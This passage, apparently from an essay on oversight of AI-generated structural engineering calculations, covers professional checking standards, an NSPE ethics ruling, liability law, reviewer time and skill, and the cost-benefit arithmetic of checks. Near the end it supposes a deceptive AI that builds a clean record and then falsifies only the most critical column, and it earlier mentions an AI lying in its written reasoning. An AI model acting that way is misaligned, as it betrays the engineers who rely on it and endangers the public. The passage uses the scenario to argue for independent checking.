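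The Institution of Structural Engineers also publishes a certificate for calculation models. The designer confirms a self-check, a technical manager confirms a review, and a chartered engineer records which of four levels of checking they carried out. From least to most thorough, the levels are looking over the design process, spot checks on critical parts, a basic search for ways the structure could collapse, and a detailed check of every element. Recording the level improves on a bare signature because a later reader can see, for example, that a "checked" beam received only a spot check. But none of the four definitions requires the engineer to redo the calculation, so even the most thorough check may be only a careful review.

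### An ethics ruling on AI-made drawings

The National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE), an American professional body, publishes rulings on what its code of ethics requires in particular cases. It cannot take away a licence, but its reasoning shows how the profession understands responsible charge. NSPE's *PE Matters* (September 2025) announced five new rulings, including *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering Practice*.

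The engineer in the case had always relied on a mentor to review drafts, but the mentor had retired. The engineer used one AI tool to draft a report on a groundwater contaminant and a second, unfamiliar tool to produce plans for groundwater infrastructure. The engineer checked the report thoroughly, comparing the key facts against journal articles, but gave the plans only a cursory review. The client then found that the plans had misaligned dimensions and lacked safety features required by local regulations.

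NSPE ruled that using AI for the plans was not unethical in itself, but that sealing them without having kept responsible charge was. It compared an AI to an engineering intern, whose supervisor should set the limits of the task, challenge the result and accept it only after understanding it. NSPE had applied the same principle in 1990, when it allowed engineers to seal drawings made with computer-aided design if they directed and controlled the work. In that earlier ruling, it had already named AI as the next step.

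NSPE defines an engineer in responsible charge as one who takes an active part from conception to completion. Someone who only reviews drawings after an AI has finished them does not qualify, even if the review is excellent. This makes sense for accountability, but it makes the engineer a less independent checker. An engineer who helped the AI decide that the beam's ends were built in is unlikely to question that assumption later. The person who seals a design therefore shouldn't also count as its independent checker. The British certificate handles this better, at least for larger structures, by requiring a separate signature from the leader of the check team.

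In the same ruling, NSPE found no general duty to tell a client about the use of AI unless the contract requires it, though it favours openness when AI plays a substantial role. IStructE tells engineers always to be upfront with clients about using AI. A checker has even more reason than a client to know, because a checker who does not know which model the designer used may consult the same one.

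### Whether good records are enough

Naser (2026) argues in *Thought Experiments for Understanding the Legality of Machine Learning in Structural Engineering* that engineers who use AI need no new duties and can meet their existing ones if they document their reasoning. Naser, an engineering professor and licensed engineer, compares pairs of projects with identical designs but different paperwork.

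In one pair of examples, machine learning predicts the forces on a building's steel connections. The first engineer supplies hand calculations, sets upper and lower bounds where no simple formula exists, explains every departure from the prediction, and states the steel grades and connection types for which the method is valid. Another competent engineer could repeat this whole design without the algorithm. The second engineer copies connection sizes from a vendor's web portal, adds a few spot checks, and cites the vendor's claim of 95% reliability.

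Naser expects courts to treat the well-documented design as a professional service. The engineer would be liable for negligence, meaning failure to take the care that competent engineers would take in similar circumstances, and professional insurance would normally cover the claim. The portal's design could look more like a product. A claimant might then argue strict liability, which applies even if nobody was careless, and accuse the engineer of "plan stamping", or sealing somebody else's work without judging it. Insurance for product claims has different terms and exclusions, and the vendor might become a co-defendant.

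The argument is persuasive about blame. It has much less bearing on safety, because Naser makes both designs in each pair adequate by construction. The thought experiments show how paperwork could affect a dispute, but not how often it prevents a beam from being designed with the wrong supports. Writing down the reasons for an assumption makes an engineer think about it, but an AI can now write those reasons too, in whatever detail the engineer asks for. A long explanation of why the ends of the beam are built in may come from the AI that made the mistake, or from one that is lying. The record is better evidence if it contains something the AI did not produce, such as the engineer's own sketch of the four-bolt joint with 441 kNm written beside it.

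Checks are often changed once their alarms become a nuisance, as in another of Naser's examples. Sensors in an office building produce a daily index of the risk that a column will punch through the floor slab. At 0.65, staff must consult the engineer if there is also a special condition, such as a large event or heavy equipment. Moving furniture keeps setting off alerts, so the engineer raises the limit for short spikes to 0.70. In one version of the example, a formal revision keeps the rule that special conditions always require a call. In the other, an e-mail gives only the new number. When a conference brings in heavy equipment and the index reaches 0.68, staff call the engineer in the first version but do nothing in the second. A firm that loosens the tolerance on its AI's calculations faces the same risk, and should record which beams the old limit still applies to.

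ACEC Research Institute's *Leading Through AI Risk* (2026) reaches conclusions close to Naser's from interviews with 21 people, including engineers, clients, insurers, lawyers and licensing officials. ACEC is the American association of engineering companies. The interviewees agreed that responsibility stays with the engineer and the firm, and that responsible charge "cannot become passive oversight". They mostly thought firms should record which assumptions the engineer accepted or rejected, and why, but saw no need to record every exchange with an AI. The legal and insurance specialists thought an AI's error creates liability only when it influences a decision without proper review. One public client did not care whether engineers use AI and said, "I care whether the answer is right." Some other owners have started writing contracts that limit the use of AI or require its disclosure.

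This small group was chosen for its experience, and the ACEC Research Institute does not claim that it represents the profession. The group's agreement is good evidence of what insurers and boards will expect of a signer, but it is not evidence that signers can meet those expectations.

### Making the developer pay

If the signer misses an error, an injured person may want to sue the company that made the AI. Software licences often limit the vendor's liability to its customer, as the agreement in Naser's portal example does.

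The European Union's revised product liability directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, treats software, including AI systems, as a product. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to put it into national law. Older products stay under the 1985 directive. An injured person must show that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the developer was careless. If technical complexity makes the proof excessively difficult, a court can presume a defect or a causal link that the claimant has shown to be likely. The developer cannot exclude this liability by contract, and an engineer's failure to spot the error does not reduce it.

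For a floor beam, the directive would matter most after a collapse that injured people. It does not cover damage to property used only for business, so the owner of an office block would have to rely on a contract or a negligence claim. Lawyers will probably argue about when a wrong calculation makes the software defective, especially if the developer told users to have an engineer check every result.

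NSPE wants to extend responsibility in another way, by holding people who design, develop, deploy or oversee AI with a direct impact on public safety to the same standards as licensed engineers. Either approach would give developers a better reason to test their systems. Neither would make the AI itself liable or provide a second check of the beam before the floor is built.

### Time, skill and an independent way to check

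Liability can make a signer want to check. Whether the check is any good depends on other things, and time is usually the first to run out. Suppose that an AI designs 300 beams a day and one engineer signs them all in eight hours. That leaves

8 × 60 / 300 = 1.6 minutes per beam.

An engineer could compare the total load with the reactions in that time, but opening the joint drawing, working out what four bolts can resist and recalculating the moment takes perhaps 20 minutes. At that rate, an engineer can check only 24 beams a day, and the threat of prosecution does not give them time to check more. IStructE raises a related concern that smaller design teams may place a heavier burden on each engineer and leave them with fewer colleagues to consult.

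A long run of correct results makes checking harder. If an AI gets 1 beam in 100 wrong and the engineer checks 20 a day, an error turns up about once a week. If the AI improves to 1 in 10,000, an error turns up about once every two years. Few people could stay equally suspicious of every beam for that long, and an engineer who has stopped checking closely will still be signing the calculations. The ACEC Research Institute also expects errors to become subtler, with obvious mistakes replaced by reasonable-looking conclusions that rest on incomplete assumptions.

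That forecast is opinion, and the interviews did not measure how many errors anyone catches. If engineers came to rely on an AI as heavily as one person relies on another at the nuclear handbook's "high dependence" level, they would miss at least half of its errors.

A firm can plant errors to test any checker, and doing so should also help keep signers alert. If one beam in every 100 contained a planted error, an engineer who checks 20 beams a day would have one to find each week, on average. Someone other than the signer must keep a list of the planted errors and remove them all before the drawings leave the office.

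Loss of skill is a slower problem. Prevatt (2026), in *AI Use in Structural Engineering Practice, and the Preservation of Engineering Judgment*, worries that firms are dividing engineering into separate tasks, such as load calculations and connection checks, which they can then automate. Engineers used to develop judgement by following a structure from design through construction and seeing where their assumptions failed. If younger engineers do only fragments of a job, a firm may keep producing good drawings for years while its staff understand them less and less, and this would be hard to see on any single project.

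Prevatt, who used a language model to help develop the article, offers no measurements. His main example is that builders have still not widely adopted methods of making houses more tornado-resistant that researchers began to identify after a tornado struck Lubbock, Texas, in 1970. That failure began decades before language models existed, and building codes explain much of it, so it is weak evidence about AI. The concern is still plausible, because the error in the 10 m beam is exactly the kind that experience teaches engineers to catch. An engineer who has only approved moment diagrams may not know that a fin plate will not hold a beam's end rigid, which is clear to someone who has watched workers bolt one up.

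IStructE suggests keeping AI design tools from the most junior engineers until they have shown they understand the process themselves. This is sensible, but it uses up some of the time the AI was supposed to save. Firms under pressure on fees will be tempted to skip it, since the effects of poor training appear years later, perhaps at another firm.

The signer also needs a way to reach the answer without relying on the AI, so they must have the same drawings and requirements as any other independent checker. An engineer with 30 years of experience and plenty of time can still approve a faulty beam if they see only the AI's summary.

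### What a check is worth

Checking costs money, and most checks find nothing. In *Optimization of Structural Design Checking* (1989), Stewart and Melchers built a decision model to find how much checking is worth its cost, and applied it to a steel rafter in a portal frame. The model selects the strategy with the highest expected utility, which is the average value of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Thorough self-checking and an overview check came out best. Adding one independent check was worthwhile only if failure would be catastrophic.

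Simple arithmetic gives a similar answer. Let p be the chance that a design contains an error that will make it fail, s the share of such errors that a check catches, L the loss from a failure, and C the cost of the check. The check pays if

p × s × L > C, or L > C / (p × s).

Suppose that 1 design in 10,000 contains such an error. The costs and catch rates below are invented.

| Check | Cost | Share of errors caught | Smallest loss that justifies it |
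|---|---|---|---|
| AI recalculation | $5 | 50% | $100,000 |
| Engineer, with no AI check before | $500 | 70% | $7.1 million |
| Engineer, after the AI check | $500 | 70% of those left | $14.3 million |
| Engineer influenced by the AI's approval | $500 | 35% of those left | $28.6 million |

A sagging floor that costs $200,000 to repair would justify paying for the AI recalculation but not for the engineer's check. A collapse that kills many people would justify both in every row. Cheap AI checks therefore make recalculation worthwhile for almost every beam, which was not true in 1989. They also weaken the financial case for a human check on ordinary beams. The ACEC Research Institute expects that courts may one day ask why a firm did not use an AI-assisted review. The firm would find that hard to answer if the review cost only $5 a beam.

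The person who decides whether to have a calculation checked may not bear the loss from an error. Stewart and Melchers' model covers both insured and uninsured designers. With a possible loss of $10 million, the engineer's check in the second row saves an average of 0.0001 × 0.7 × $10 million = $700, which is more than its $500 cost. A designer whose insurance covers everything above the first $50,000 saves only $3.50 on average. Avoiding a damaged reputation, higher premiums and the risk to the licence adds to that saving, but perhaps not enough to reach $500. This is a strong reason for laws and clients to require independent checks on dangerous structures.

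The arithmetic also depends on p, which a firm can estimate only for honest mistakes. A deceptive AI could calculate 10,000 beams correctly and falsify only the column under the grandstand, where L is largest. Its good record would make a human check look like a waste of money on the one part that needed it. The case for recomputing every critical part therefore holds whatever p a firm estimates from the AI's record.

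Engineers' checking time is now the scarce part of the work. A firm with two engineers who can each check 24 critical beams a day should release no more than 48 a day for construction, even if its AI has finished the calculations for 300.
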